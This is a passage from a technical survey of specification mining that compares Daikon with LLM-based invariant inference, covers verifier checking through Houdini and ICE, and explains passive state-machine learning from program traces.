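| Total time, 11 projects | 566 minutes | 2,817 minutes |
| Total disk space, 11 projects | 27 GB | 827 GB |
| Language model use | 107 million tokens, about $55 | none |

For the false-positive comparison, the researchers drew 50 properties from each tool's output for 19 methods of the six projects. One of them rewrote Daikon's properties as Java expressions, so that the notation would not reveal their origin, and the other two judged all 100 independently. They agreed on 89, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. The blinding was probably incomplete, because any property that called a project method had to come from Oca.

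The judges accepted a property only if it followed from both the code and the intention the programmer had expressed in it, which is a stricter standard than being true in all runs. If the 50 properties were independent draws, the 95% ranges would be roughly 10–31% for Oca and 63–86% for Daikon, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the gap may come from the traces, however, because Daikon could not process a complete trace on three of the six projects, and the researchers gave it one that skipped many later visits to each program point. Some of the skipped visits might have refuted properties that the judges counted against Daikon.

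The experiment measured precision but not recall. Daikon reported 498,100 properties for the six projects and Oca reported 20,518. If only a quarter of Daikon's properties are valid, its list may still contain more valid ones than Oca's, but a reader would have to separate them from three times as many invalid ones.

Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, measured something closer to recall for model-written postconditions. They took 420 methods from real Python and Java projects and made about 24 faulty variants of each, for example by changing a condition. They counted a set of postconditions as complete if the original method satisfied it in all tests and every faulty variant violated it. GPT-5 wrote complete sets for at most 17% of the Python methods and 43% of the Java methods. Models wrote correct postconditions far more often than complete ones.

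The bug experiment simulated a developer who does not yet know about a bug. Both tools inferred properties from the faulty version of a program, using all its tests except those that reveal the bug. The researchers then ran the revealing tests. They credited a tool with exposing the bug if these tests violated one of the tool's properties and the corrected program never violated that property. In one case, a method that returns a sum of squared errors should never return a negative number, but rounding produced about −7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Both tools had inferred that the result is at least 0, so they exposed this bug.

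Oca's lead of nine bugs to four depends heavily on one project, Collections, where it exposed all five bugs and Daikon exposed one. On the other four projects, Oca exposed four bugs and Daikon three. Daikon's difficulties with scale also affected the choice of projects. Arvan and colleagues had to drop ten of the 16 candidates because recording the traces took more than 72 hours.

Running time varied just as much. Daikon was faster on four of the 11 projects, and a single project, Netty, accounts for more than half of Daikon's total time. Daikon's figures would be much worse if they included the failed attempts at complete traces, one of which filled 2.3 terabytes. All of Oca's results come from gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so they are weak evidence of what a current model would propose.

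### Tests written to refute candidates

Language models can also write tests that a project's own suite lacks. In *Improving Dynamic Specification Inference with LLM-Generated Counterexamples*, Balestra, Nolasco and colleagues (2026) gave models properties inferred by SpecFuzzer and asked for tests that would violate them. SpecFuzzer (Molina, 2022) generates candidate properties from a grammar of possible expressions and uses Daikon to discard those that the available tests contradict. The model-written tests eliminated up to 11.68% of the remaining invalid properties, which raised precision by up to 7% without changing recall.

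If a method requires a sorted list and a model writes a test with an unsorted one, the test refutes a correct precondition. Recall was unchanged, so this evidently did not happen often enough to matter. But even in the best case, about 88% of the invalid properties survived.

Searching for counterexamples predates language models. *Adversarial specification mining* describes a tool, DICE, that infers rules about the order of events and then directs a test generator toward runs that break them. Extra tests also change how many of a model's own specifications appear valid. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, 32 of the postconditions that Claude 3.7 wrote, or 9.6% of those that passed all the hand-written tests, failed once automatically generated tests were added.

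### Properties that the runs contradict

Oca discards a candidate as soon as a run contradicts it. This is right if the program is correct, but a run of a buggy program may contradict a candidate that correctly describes the intended behavior. *SEMLOC* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps such candidates and uses them to find the faulty line.

One example is softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities. A careful implementation subtracts the largest number from all of them first, which prevents overflow without changing the result. The faulty version adds the largest number instead. For the input [0, 1], the shifted values are [1, 2] when they should be [−1, 0], but the final probabilities are still correct and the test passes. For [1000, 1001], the values overflow and the test fails.

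A language model can propose the invariant that no shifted value should be positive. This describes the bug exactly, but the passing tests violate it as well as the failing ones, because they all execute the faulty line. So Daikon could not infer it from these runs, and Oca would eliminate it.

The tool, SemLoc, inserts each property as a check at a particular place in the code, runs all the tests and gives the property a score:

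score = f / √(F × (f + p))

F is the number of failing tests, f the number of failing tests that violate the property, and p the number of passing tests that violate it. In the softmax example, two of the four tests fail and all four violate the property about shifted values, so its score is 2 / √(2 × 4), or about 0.71. Only the two failing tests violate a second property, that every result lies between 0 and 1, so it scores 1. But SemLoc checks this second property where the function returns, so a violation shows only that something went wrong earlier. SemLoc multiplies scores for properties checked at the return by 0.3 and scores for those checked at a specific line by 0.6, so the faulty line ranks first, with 0.42 against 0.30.

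Yang and colleagues collected 809 real bugs from 750 Python projects, each confined to a single expression, and checked and scored Daikon's invariants and properties written by language models in the same way. Daikon's invariants ranked the faulty line first in 3.8% of the programs, compared with 32.2% for the model-written properties, averaged over four models. Daikon supplied 78 invariants per program and the models 3.4 properties, but in 451 of the programs no failing test violated any of Daikon's invariants.

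The models' prompt included the failing tests and their error messages, while Daikon had only the passing runs. The models were also instructed to propose properties that are false in the failing tests and to attach one property to the line most likely to be faulty. A property's location determines which line it points to, so the 32.2% partly measures how well the models identified the faulty line. When given the same inputs and asked directly for suspicious lines instead of properties, the four models ranked the faulty line first in 82.0% of cases.

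The corrected programs provide a better test of whether the properties express intent. Of the properties that failing tests violated, 51.9% were also false in the corrected program. Some merely negated the bug. In one program, a line computed size/2 − 1 with ordinary division where it needed whole-number division, and a model proposed that the result should differ from size/2 − 1, which is the correct value when size is even.

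### Names and comments as evidence of intent

Daikon infers invariants from recorded values. A language model uses the program's text, which contains many hints about what the programmers intended, such as a method's name, a comment on a special case, or the usual form of a familiar algorithm. The model combines these hints into a guess about the program's purpose, which template-based tools do not make. How well the approach works on other code depends on which hints the model needs.

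Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced the names in programs with meaningless ones, leaving their behavior unchanged, and asked models to summarize them. With the original names, GPT-4o recognized one program as the game Minesweeper. Without them, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Across a set of such classes, its summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 points out of 100, with GPT-4o itself as the judge. DeepSeek V3 lost only 11 points. On solutions to programming-contest problems, GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. These programs already have very short names, and the algorithm itself reveals the purpose. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) reports a similar result for recognizing standard algorithms, where random names reduced recall by only 4–5 percentage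 points and precision improved.

Names also affect how models judge specific properties. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) asked models whether the expected results stated in tests were correct. Renaming the tests and their variables to test0, var0 and so on lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by up to 15.4 points, and that of Codestral, a model specialized in code, by at most 6.6.

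In the same study, the code in the prompt strongly influenced the model's guess. GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of correct expected results when its prompt contained the correct class. When the researchers planted a bug in the class, it accepted only 65% of the same results, because it often followed what the code did. The pattern remained with GPT-4o-mini even when the prompt warned that the code might be faulty. A model given buggy code may therefore propose an invariant that describes the bug, and test runs of that code will support the invariant.

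Wrong names can mislead a model as well. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when reconstructing deliberately scrambled code. Even neutral renaming can change the output. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, Aditi (2026) had two small models write formal properties for 40 hardware descriptions. The properties had to state the conditions under which each assignment happens, which the code determines completely. With neutral names, one model's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 63.7%, but 19.5% of the properties it had got right with the original names became wrong.

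Arvan and colleagues did not run Oca on code without meaningful names. The summarization results suggest that it would still do reasonably well on a sorting routine but much worse on a method whose purpose comes from a particular business or game. Test runs would not reveal the difference, because a property that merely restates a line of code is true in every run and so survives. The false-positive rate could therefore stay low while the output became useless. The units of a trained neural network have no meaningful names to hint at their purpose.

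## Checking inferred invariants with a program verifier

Daikon and Oca both report properties that no recorded run contradicts. A verifier can check whether such a property holds in every run by calculating with symbols that stand for any value. If the code has no loops, the calculation has a fixed number of steps. But a loop may repeat any number of times, so the verifier can't follow it pass by pass to the end and needs an inductive invariant instead.

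### Inductive invariants

An inductive invariant is a property that is true on entry to the loop and that each pass through the loop preserves. These are the two requirements of Hoare's rule. To be useful, the invariant must also be strong enough to prove whatever the programmer wants to know after the loop. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, give the three conditions names. With P for what holds before the loop, B for the loop's condition, I for the invariant and Q for the property to prove afterwards, they are:

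- Establishment: P implies I.
- Preservation: if I and B are true before the loop body, I is true after it.
- Post-condition: if I is true and B is false, Q is true.

Each of these conditions involves at most one pass. The verifier turns each condition into a logical formula and gives it to a solver, a program that tries to prove the formula or find values that make it false. If the solver proves establishment and preservation, the invariant I also holds in unrecorded runs.

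A property can be true in every run and still fail the preservation check. In an example from Li and colleagues, a variable j counts from 1 to m, and each pass either adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it. Since a starts at 0, it stays between −m and m. But if the verifier assumes only this range and that the loop is about to run again, a could already equal m, and adding 1 would take it out of the range. No run reaches a = m with a pass remaining, but these assumptions allow it.

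The solution is to prove the stronger claim that a lies between −(j−1) and j−1, and that j lies between 1 and m+1. Each pass raises j by 1 and changes a by 1, so both statements stay true. When the loop ends, j is m+1, so a lies between −m and m.

### Deleting candidates with Houdini

Houdini, which Flanagan and Leino introduced in 2001 for the Java verifier ESC/Java, takes a list of candidate invariants and finds the ones that a verifier can prove together. It first deletes candidates that may be false on entry. It then assumes that all the others hold before a pass and deletes any that the verifier cannot prove still hold afterwards. It repeats this step until it deletes none.

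Consider a loop that counts up to n, where n is at least 0:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
```

Suppose that the tests never used an n above 7, so that an inference tool proposes i ≥ 0, i ≤ n and i ≤ 7. Houdini would handle them as follows:

| Candidate | Entry, with i = 0 | Round 1, assuming all three | Round 2, assuming i ≥ 0 and i ≤ n |
|---|---|---|---|
| i ≥ 0 | true | i + 1 ≥ 0 follows from i ≥ 0 | follows as before |
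| i ≤ n | true, since n ≥ 0 | i + 1 ≤ n follows from i < n | follows as before |
| i ≤ 7 | true | fails for i = 7 and n = 8, since i becomes 8 | already deleted |

Round 2 deletes nothing, so Houdini stops, and the two remaining candidates hold in all runs. The loop ends when i < n is false, so i ≥ n at the exit. Since i ≤ n also holds there, i = n.

The rounds are necessary because the proof of one candidate can depend on another. If the list had also contained i ≤ 8, that candidate would have survived round 1, because i ≤ 7 before the pass implies i ≤ 8 after it. With i ≤ 7 removed, i ≤ 8 would fail in round 2 for i = 8 and n = 9.

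If the solver can decide every check, Houdini finds the largest inductive subset of the candidates. While all members of that subset are among the assumptions, the verifier can re-establish each one, so Houdini never deletes any of them. Houdini needs at most one more round than there are candidates, because every round except the last deletes at least one. But it doesn't add missing candidates. If "a is between −m and m" were the only candidate for the loop from Li and colleagues, Houdini would delete it even though it is true, because it isn't inductive on its own.

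### Learning from counterexamples

When the candidates are insufficient, a tool must construct new ones. One approach divides the work between a learner and a teacher. The learner proposes a formula that fits a set of example states. Each state is one set of values for the variables, like a row of a trace. The teacher uses a solver to check the formula against the program and returns a counterexample if the check fails. Test runs supply only positive examples, which are states that the program reaches and the invariant must include. Negative examples are states that the invariant must exclude because they would lead the program to violate the property being proved.

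Garg, Löding and colleagues (2014) showed in *ICE* that examples of states to include and states to exclude are not enough. If establishment fails, the solver finds a state that the formula should have included. If the post-condition fails, it finds one that the formula should have excluded. But if preservation fails, it finds a state that the formula includes and a second state, reached from the first after one pass through the loop, that the formula excludes. The correct invariant might include both states or exclude both, and the solver's answer doesn't settle which.

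The example program searches an array of 100 elements for a 1. The element at position p is 1, and p can be any position from 25 to 74. The index i counts up from 0, and j changes from 0 to 1 when the search finds a 1. The goal is to prove that j is 1 at the end. If we write states as (i, j, p), the positive examples include (0, 0, 25) and (1, 0, 25), and the negative ones include (99, 0, 25) and (100, 0, 25).

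A learner might propose "if i > 50, then j = 1", which fits all of these examples. But the solver finds that a pass can lead from (50, 0, 25), which satisfies the formula, to (51, 0, 25), which does not. No run reaches (50, 0, 25), because the search would already have found the 1 at position 25. A teacher limited to positive and negative examples cannot tell this from the failed check, so it doesn't know whether to label the first state negative or the second positive. Earlier algorithms picked one of the two, and a wrong choice could rule out every correct invariant and keep the learner running forever.

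ICE stands for examples, counterexamples and implications. Its teacher gives the learner the pair of states and requires any formula that includes the earlier state to include the later one too. The learner can satisfy this by excluding the earlier state or including the later one. Given enough examples, a learner biased toward simple formulas arrives at "if i > p, then j = 1", which is inductive and proves the goal. If the learner chooses from a finite set of formulas that contains a correct invariant, it is certain to find one, because each counterexample eliminates the current formula and never eliminates a correct invariant.

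Garg and colleagues point out that Houdini is a special case of ICE. Whenever a preservation check fails, Houdini weakens the formula until it includes the later state. It does not use negative examples, so the property the programmer wants to prove does not affect the search.

### Daikon's output in ESC/Java

Nimmer and Ernst (2002), in *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications*, tested how much of Daikon's output a verifier could prove. They inserted Daikon's likely invariants into Java programs and ran ESC/Java, which tried to prove both the invariants and the absence of run-time errors such as reading outside an array. The 11 programs had between 28 and 1,031 lines of code, not counting comments and blank lines. Three came from a textbook, one from Java's standard library and seven from assignments in a programming course.

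Nimmer and Ernst then edited the properties until everything verified, making as few changes as possible. They counted a reported property as right if ESC/Java proved it, and as missing if they had to add it to complete the proof. The last row covers all 11 programs, and the others show some of the best and worst results:

| Program | Lines of code | Proved | Not proved | Missing | Precision | Recall |
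|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Queue | 56 | 42 | 0 | 13 | 100% | 76% |
| Sets of street numbers | 201 | 22 | 7 | 1 | 76% | 96% |
| Polynomials | 498 | 70 | 10 | 1 | 88% | 99% |
| Driving directions | 1,031 | 145 | 3 | 35 | 98% | 81% |
| All 11 programs | 2,449 | 530 | 24 | 55 | 96% | 91% |

This 96% precision, measured on small programs, is far above the 24% that Arvan and colleagues found for Daikon on large projects. Some of the difference comes from the tests. Nimmer and Ernst wrote or extended the test suites of ten of the 11 programs, usually in under half an hour, and used Daikon's output to find the gaps. For example, a property that ESC/Java could not prove revealed that the original tests had never made the queue wrap around the end of its array. Nimmer and Ernst also ignored properties that ESC/Java's language can't express, including many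 about sequences. Unlike the judges in the later study, they did not assess whether a property matched the programmer's intention.

ESC/Java also ignores arithmetic overflow and assumes that every loop runs at most once, so passing its checks is weaker evidence than an inductive proof. Most of the properties it failed to prove were true, including all ten in the polynomial program. For example, that program never stores a coefficient of zero, so Daikon was right to report that looking up a stored coefficient never returns zero. ESC/Java could not prove this because its language had no way to refer to the elements of the collection that held the coefficients, and so no way to state that they were all nonzero.

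The exercise also exposed a bug in Java's standard library. Daikon reported that a vector's elements were never null when the program converted the vector to text. Nimmer and Ernst found that the conversion crashed on null elements, which their tests had missed despite covering all of the code.

In a user study, Nimmer and Ernst asked 41 programmers to verify three small programs with ESC/Java, and compared Houdini and Daikon as aids. Ernst and colleagues report that Daikon's output led to significantly better results. They also report that Daikon helped to automatically generate about 90% of the lemmas and proof steps in proofs of three distributed algorithms.

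### Loop invariants from language models

Much recent work, like Oca, uses language models to guess invariants, but checks the guesses with a verifier. These systems do very well on short programs that compute with numbers. Using GPT-4.1, Li and colleagues' tool LORIS solved 445 of 460 single-loop C programs in at least one of five runs, and succeeded in 93.1% of all runs. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (King, Koutavas and Kovács, 2025) reports a 99.5% success rate on 150 Java programs, many with arrays. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports correct loop invariants for all 110 programs in its benchmark, which are written in the verification language Dafny and include some with nested loops.

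Preservation is also the hardest condition for language models. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, asked GPT-4o for formulas that had to satisfy only one of the three conditions at a time. Its success rate was 45% for establishment, 40% for the post-condition and 15% for preservation. With instructions and worked examples, the best success rate for complete invariants on their 210 problems was 78%. Given the verifier's error report, models repaired at most 16% of wrong invariants.

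LORIS gives the model more specific feedback. For the loop that changes a by 1 in each pass, GPT-4o proposed the right bounds on a but omitted the bound that j is at most m+1. Given only the feedback that its invariants were insufficient, it replaced the bounds on a with −m and m, which are true but not inductive. LORIS instead has the model write a proof in ordinary language. A language model then translates each step into a formula, which a solver checks. In this case, the solver rejected the step from "j is greater than m" to "j is m+1". Given this error, the model added the missing bound. Of the 445 programs that LORIS solved with GPT-4.1, 140 needed such feedback in every successful run.

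A correct invariant may still be of little help. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, give an example in which the goal is to prove that x is never 700. It is correct that x is always positive, but this doesn't exclude 700. It is also correct that x always leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and this does exclude it, because 700 is divisible by 7. (Daikon's template for remainders could propose this property.)

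Wei and colleagues tested nine models on 866 C programs, which averaged 52 lines, compared with 18 to 25 in four earlier benchmarks. The verifier, UAutomizer, confirmed the model's invariant for between 342 programs (Llama-3.1-8B, a small model) and 710 (GPT-5.2). But UAutomizer can also find invariants by itself. With a limit of 60 seconds per program, GPT-5.2's invariants let it solve only 21 programs that it could not solve alone, and with a limit of 500 seconds, only one.

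The researchers examined 50 cases in which the verifier ran out of time. Only seven of the invariants were wrong. Nineteen repeated the property to be proved, four were nearly identical to it, and nine were trivial. However, on a separate set of programs that UAutomizer could not solve in ten minutes, GPT-5.2's invariants led to 24 solutions, so models do sometimes provide an invariant that the verifier needs.

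Success rates are much lower for code that works with linked data in memory. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) had three models write specifications for 303 functions, based on three kinds of description. Proofs in the VeriFast verifier often need auxiliary lemmas and definitions of the data structures, as well as loop invariants. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the 2,727 outputs, but only about 12% of those for functions with loops. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 are no longer among the strongest models, so the figures for LORIS and Quokka probably understate what current models can do. The VeriFast results still suggest that high scores on short numerical loops don't carry over to other kinds of code.

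### What a proof leaves open

A verifier compares a property with the code, so it can prove a property that describes a bug, as with the array-sum program that leaves out the last element. In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem with BMC-Agent, a tool in which a language model proposes a function's preconditions and postconditions from its code and its callers. The callers provide independent evidence of the function's purpose, such as the checks they make before calling it and how they use the result.

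A proof may also rest on a precondition that is only a guess, because a verifier that checks a procedure by itself assumes the precondition, which callers must satisfy. ESC/Java accepted the invariant Daikon had inferred that the stack never contains null, which was an artifact of the tests. The proof presumably relied on a precondition inferred from the same tests, that callers never push null.

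Sun and colleagues give an example of how this can hide a fault. A function reads four bytes from a given address without checking that they exist. The verifier finds a failure when the precondition is that the address is not null, but it proves the same code safe when the precondition is that four readable bytes exist. The callers in their example do check the length first, but code outside the project could pass the function a shorter block of memory, and it would then read past the end.

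A proof establishes very little if its assumptions contradict each other, because every property then follows from them. BMC-Agent treats a proof as inconclusive if the verifier reports success without checking any condition. Its proofs are bounded, so they cover only executions up to a chosen number of steps.

A property can be true even when the verifier fails to prove it. Finding loop invariants is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every program. The proof may need another invariant that nobody proposed, or the solver may run out of time. In one of LORIS's failures, the model proposed a true invariant that was not inductive because it didn't mention the variable `flag`. After feedback that preservation had failed, the model weakened the invariant to a statement about remainders, which the verifier could prove but which wasn't enough to prove the goal.

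A counterexample to preservation may start from a state that no run reaches, so it doesn't prove that the invariant is false. BMC-Agent therefore checks whether callers can produce the inputs in a counterexample and then tries to reproduce the failure by running the program.

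## Learning state machines from recorded traces

A verifier can check rules about the order of events as well as properties of values. For example, a state machine with two states can express the rule that a program must open a file before reading from it. Passive learning builds such a machine from existing traces. Unlike an active learner, a passive learner cannot try new inputs, so it must infer from the recorded sequences alone which other sequences are allowed.

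Most passive learners follow the same steps. Someone chooses which events to record, and a tool cuts each trace into short sequences that concern one object or a few related ones. The tool then combines these sequences into a tree and merges states that look alike until no two do.

### Choosing events and cutting traces

Ammons and colleagues recorded calls to library functions as events. Their tracer replaces each function with a wrapper that calls the original and records the call.

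A raw trace that mixes calls on different objects is a poor input for a learner. Suppose a program allocates n blocks of memory and then frees them all, so its trace has n allocations followed by n frees. No finite state machine can express this pattern for every n, because such a machine can count only up to a fixed number. But if the tool makes a separate sequence for each block and gives every block the same name, each sequence is "allocate, free".

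Ammons and colleagues' tool cuts a trace into sequences of related calls. For each function, an expert specifies which arguments and results can change an object's state and which depend on it. The tool starts from a call of a kind the user has chosen and follows the resulting dependencies between calls backwards and forwards, up to a maximum number of calls. With "accept" as the starting call, a server's trace yields one sequence for each accepted connection. If the order of two calls doesn't matter, the tool puts them in a standard order so that the learner receives fewer distinct sequences.

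The links rely on equal values, so they can be wrong. *Strauss* (Ammons, 2003), a dissertation on a later version of the tool, describes a search for the calls that supply a timestamp to one function. The tool proposed 44 possible sources, many of them in functions that draw lines or text. The value 0 occurs so often that it linked unrelated calls.

Some traces have no identifiers for linking related events. Nadimi and Zheng (2026), in *AutoFlows++*, study messages between the parts of a chip. Two processors share a cache, which sends a request to main memory when it lacks the data a processor requested. The memory request doesn't show which processor it is for. In one example, processor 1 requests data, processor 0 requests data twice, and the cache then sends one request to memory. The cache answers processor 1 before memory has replied, so the memory request must have been for processor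 0. A tool that assigns messages in order of arrival may already have wrongly assigned it to processor 1. Nadimi and Zheng therefore look first for patterns between pairs of components, where fewer messages mix, and then combine these patterns into longer sequences.

### Prefix trees and the k-tails rule

Suppose that a program uses each file for reading or for writing but never for both, and that the tool has extracted five sequences:

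- open, close
- open, read, close
- open, read, read, close
- open, read, read, read, close
- open, write, close

A prefix tree is a state machine that accepts exactly these sequences. It has one state for every distinct beginning, so sequences share states until they differ. Here it has 11 states:

| State | Events so far | Possible next events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | open |
| 1 | open | close, read, write |
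| 2 | open, read | close, read |
| 3 | open, read, read | close, read |
| 4 | open, read, read, read | close |
| 5 | open, write | close |
| 6 to 10 | one of the five complete sequences | none |

The tree does not generalize. For instance, it rejects a file with four reads. To generalize, the learner has to treat some of the tree's states as the same state.

The k-tails rule merges two states if the same continuations of length up to k can follow them. With k = 1, only the next event matters, so the last column of the table decides. States 2 and 3 merge, as do states 4 and 5 and the five final states. The learner then compares the merged states again. No two of them agree, so it stops with five states:

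| State | open | read | write | close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | to 1 | | | |
| 1 | | to 2/3 | to 4/5 | to end |
| 2/3 | | to 2/3 or 4/5 | | to end |
| 4/5 | | | | to end |
| end | | | | |

The tree had a "read" transition from state 2 to state 3. After the merge, this transition loops from state 2/3 back to state 2/3, so the machine accepts any number of reads between open and close. This generalization is correct, though the recorded sequences contain at most three reads. The machine still accepts only one write, since no recorded sequence has more.

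This machine is nondeterministic because "read" can lead from 2/3 to two different states. Deterministic machines have at most one transition per event from each state, which makes them easier to follow and check. A learner can force determinism by merging the two targets, 2/3 and 4/5. But the machine also reaches 4/5 after a write, so the merge allows a read to follow a write. The merged machine therefore accepts "open, write, read, close", which breaks the program's rule. A standard construction avoids this error by tracking every state the machine could be in. It produces a deterministic machine that accepts the same sequences as the original, although it may need many more states.

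A larger k prevents bad merges but requires longer traces before the learner generalizes. With k = 2, two more reads can follow state 2 but not state 3, so these states no longer merge. Only states 4 and 5 and the final states still merge, and the resulting machine accepts just the five recorded sequences. Adding a sixth sequence with four reads would restore the loop.

The result also depends on how a continuation is defined. Biermann and Feldman's original 1972 rule compares only continuations that complete a sequence (Lo and Khoo, 2006, *SMArTIC*). In the example, a single "close" completes the sequence from each of states 1 to 5, so with k = 1 the original rule would merge all five, and the machine would accept any mixture of reads and writes.

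### Limits on learning from examples

The five sequences don't show whether a fourth read is allowed. In such cases the k-tails rule always produces a loop, which could be wrong for a login procedure that allows exactly three attempts.

Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can avoid this problem in general. In his setting, a learner receives allowed sequences one at a time and proposes a machine after each. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct machine and never changes it again. Ammons and colleagues summarize the argument, which also works for the file example. Suppose someone shows the learner only sequences with at most three reads. If three is the maximum, the learner must eventually settle on that rule to succeed. Once it does, the person adds a sequence with four reads and keeps to at most four until the learner settles on that maximum, and so on. The rule "any number of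 reads" allows every one of these sequences, but the learner never settles on it because it keeps changing its machine forever. Both kinds of rule are regular, meaning that a finite state machine can express them, so no learner can identify every regular language from allowed sequences alone.

Forbidden sequences remove this obstacle. Gold showed that a learner given both allowed and forbidden sequences, correctly labeled, can eventually identify any regular language. It can list all machines from smallest to largest and always propose the first that fits the examples. This method is slow, and in 1978 Gold proved that finding the smallest deterministic machine that fits given allowed and forbidden sequences is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Without forbidden sequences, the smallest machine is always a single state that accepts everything, which is useless. State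 merging runs quickly but doesn't guarantee the smallest machine.

A few forbidden sequences may not be enough to find the right rule. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell et al., 2026) describes a tool that infers rules for a game in which a player crosses a grid to a goal without falling into any of three holes. From two successful and two failed games, the tool inferred that the player must never move up. This rule separates the successful games from the failed ones, but a player that follows it walks straight down into a hole. With this failure added, the tool inferred that the player must avoid two of the holes, and after one more failure it included the third. The final rule compares the player's position with the positions of the holes, so it also works on boards with a different layout.

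Ammons and colleagues considered another way around Gold's result, by assuming that traces occur with certain probabilities and approximating those probabilities. This problem also has no efficient solution in general. An efficient solution exists for deterministic machines without loops, but many interesting program rules have loops, so Ammons and colleagues used a merging method without a guarantee.

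### Traces from programs with bugs

Gold assumed that every example is allowed. Traces of real programs may contain bugs, and a learner that accepts every recorded sequence will include them in its rule. Ammons and colleagues therefore used a probabilistic automaton, a state machine that records how often each transition occurs. Their learner is a variant of k-tails that compares how likely two states are to produce the same continuations. A second step removes rare transitions, on the assumption that mistakes are rare, and then discards the frequencies.

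The tool calculates how likely a run is to use each transition at least once and removes transitions whose likelihood is below a limit. It does this because raw counts are a misleading measure of rarity. If the traces enter and leave a loop five times but go around it 10,000 times, the transition into the loop has a low count even though every run has to use it.

The researchers tested the approach on programs for X11, a system for displaying windows on Unix computers. Under a copy-and-paste rule in X11's manual, a program that claims ownership of the selected text must pass along the timestamp of the event that prompted the claim, such as a mouse click. The researchers tried to recover this rule from traces of widely distributed programs. Mining all the traces together failed because several of them violated the rule.

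They then processed 16 programs one at a time, in random order. The tool inferred a first machine from one program, and an expert checked it. The tool compared each further trace with the current machine and added the trace to the training set if it fitted. Otherwise, the expert decided whether the machine was too narrow or the program was at fault. This revealed two bugs and three harmless violations by programs that used the selection mechanism for their own communication. The final machine had six states and nine transitions, and it matched the manual's rule closely.

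The process relied heavily on the expert, who had to inspect 12 of the 16 traces. There were also too few traces to remove rare transitions automatically, so the expert did that by hand, keeping 12 of the 27 states. When the researchers ran the automatic method for comparison, it disagreed with the expert on five of the 27 states. The experiment shows that mining can make a known rule precise and identify programs that break it, but it is weak evidence that a tool could have found the rule without help.

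In his dissertation, Ammons extended the work to 90 traces of 72 X11 programs and obtained 17 useful specifications. Some began as rules in a manual, and others came from an automatic search for related calls. A simple checker compared the traces with the specifications and found 199 serious errors, counting each kind at most once per program. They included violations of the selection rule, calls that wasted time, and resources that programs never released. The checker raised only a handful of false alarms. None of the 17 specifications contained a loop, so the errors were violations of fairly simple rules, such as a requirement that a value come from a certain kind of call.

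Lo and Khoo measured the cost of removing rare transitions. They generated traces from a known state machine for a program that transfers files, put errors into 10% of them, and compared the learned machine with the original. For state machines, precision is the share of sequences generated by the learned machine that the correct machine accepts. Recall is the share of sequences generated by the correct machine that the learned one accepts. The averages over 100 repetitions were:

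| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | 0.225 | 1.000 |
| Learner, then removal of rare transitions | 0.289 | 0.581 |
| Filtering of faulty traces, then learner | 0.263 | 0.984 |
| Grouping of similar traces, then learner | 0.426 | 1.000 |
| Filtering, grouping, then learner | 0.484 | 0.981 |

Removing rare transitions discarded over 40% of the correct behavior and hardly improved precision. Lo and Khoo instead remove suspicious traces before learning. Their filter finds rules that hold in at least 80% of cases but not all, such as "a login is later followed by a logout", and removes the traces that break them. It removed 43% of the faulty traces and 4% of the valid ones. But most of the improvement in precision came from grouping similar traces. The tool learns a separate machine from each group and then combines the machines, so a bad merge in one group doesn't affect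 the others. Even then, more than half of the sequences the final machine generated were wrong.

### Rules from templates

Daikon's approach of filling in templates also works for the order of events. Instead of a complete state machine, the tool reports a list of separate rules, each about two or three events. *Adversarial specification mining* uses six common templates for pairs of events. The five file sequences satisfy a rule of every type:

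| Template | Rule for the file sequences | Support |
|---|---|---|
| a is always followed later by b | open is followed by close | 5 |
| a is never followed later by b | write is never followed by read | 1 |
| a always has b somewhere before it | read comes after open | 6 |
| a is always followed immediately by b | write is followed immediately by close | 1 |
| a is never followed immediately by b | read is never followed immediately by write | 6 |
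| a always has b immediately before it | write comes immediately after open | 1 |

Support is the number of times a rule could have failed but did not. Three of these rules depend on a single write. One of them, that no read follows a write, is correct for this program. The other two imply that a program can write to a file only once, which is probably just a coincidence in the traces.

Texada, a 2015 tool that accepts any template written in linear temporal logic, lets the user set a minimum support and confidence. Confidence is the support divided by the number of times the rule could have failed. If 194 of 200 opened files are later closed, the rule "open is followed by close" has support 194 and confidence 97%. A minimum confidence of 100% would discard this rule, while 95% would keep it, and the six exceptions would be worth checking for bugs. A rule about an event that never occurs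 cannot fail and has 100% confidence by convention, so a minimum support is needed to exclude it.

Perracotta, an earlier tool from 2006, infers rules about recurring pairs of events. It was designed for imperfect traces, and accepts a rule if a large enough share of the trace obeys it. Such thresholds, like the removal of rare transitions, rely on mistakes being less common than correct behavior. They cannot distinguish a rare mistake from a rare but legitimate use.

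Some state-machine learners first infer rules and then reject any merge that would break one. In the file example, the rule that no read follows a write would have blocked the merge that made the deterministic machine wrong.

### Learned similarity and directed tests

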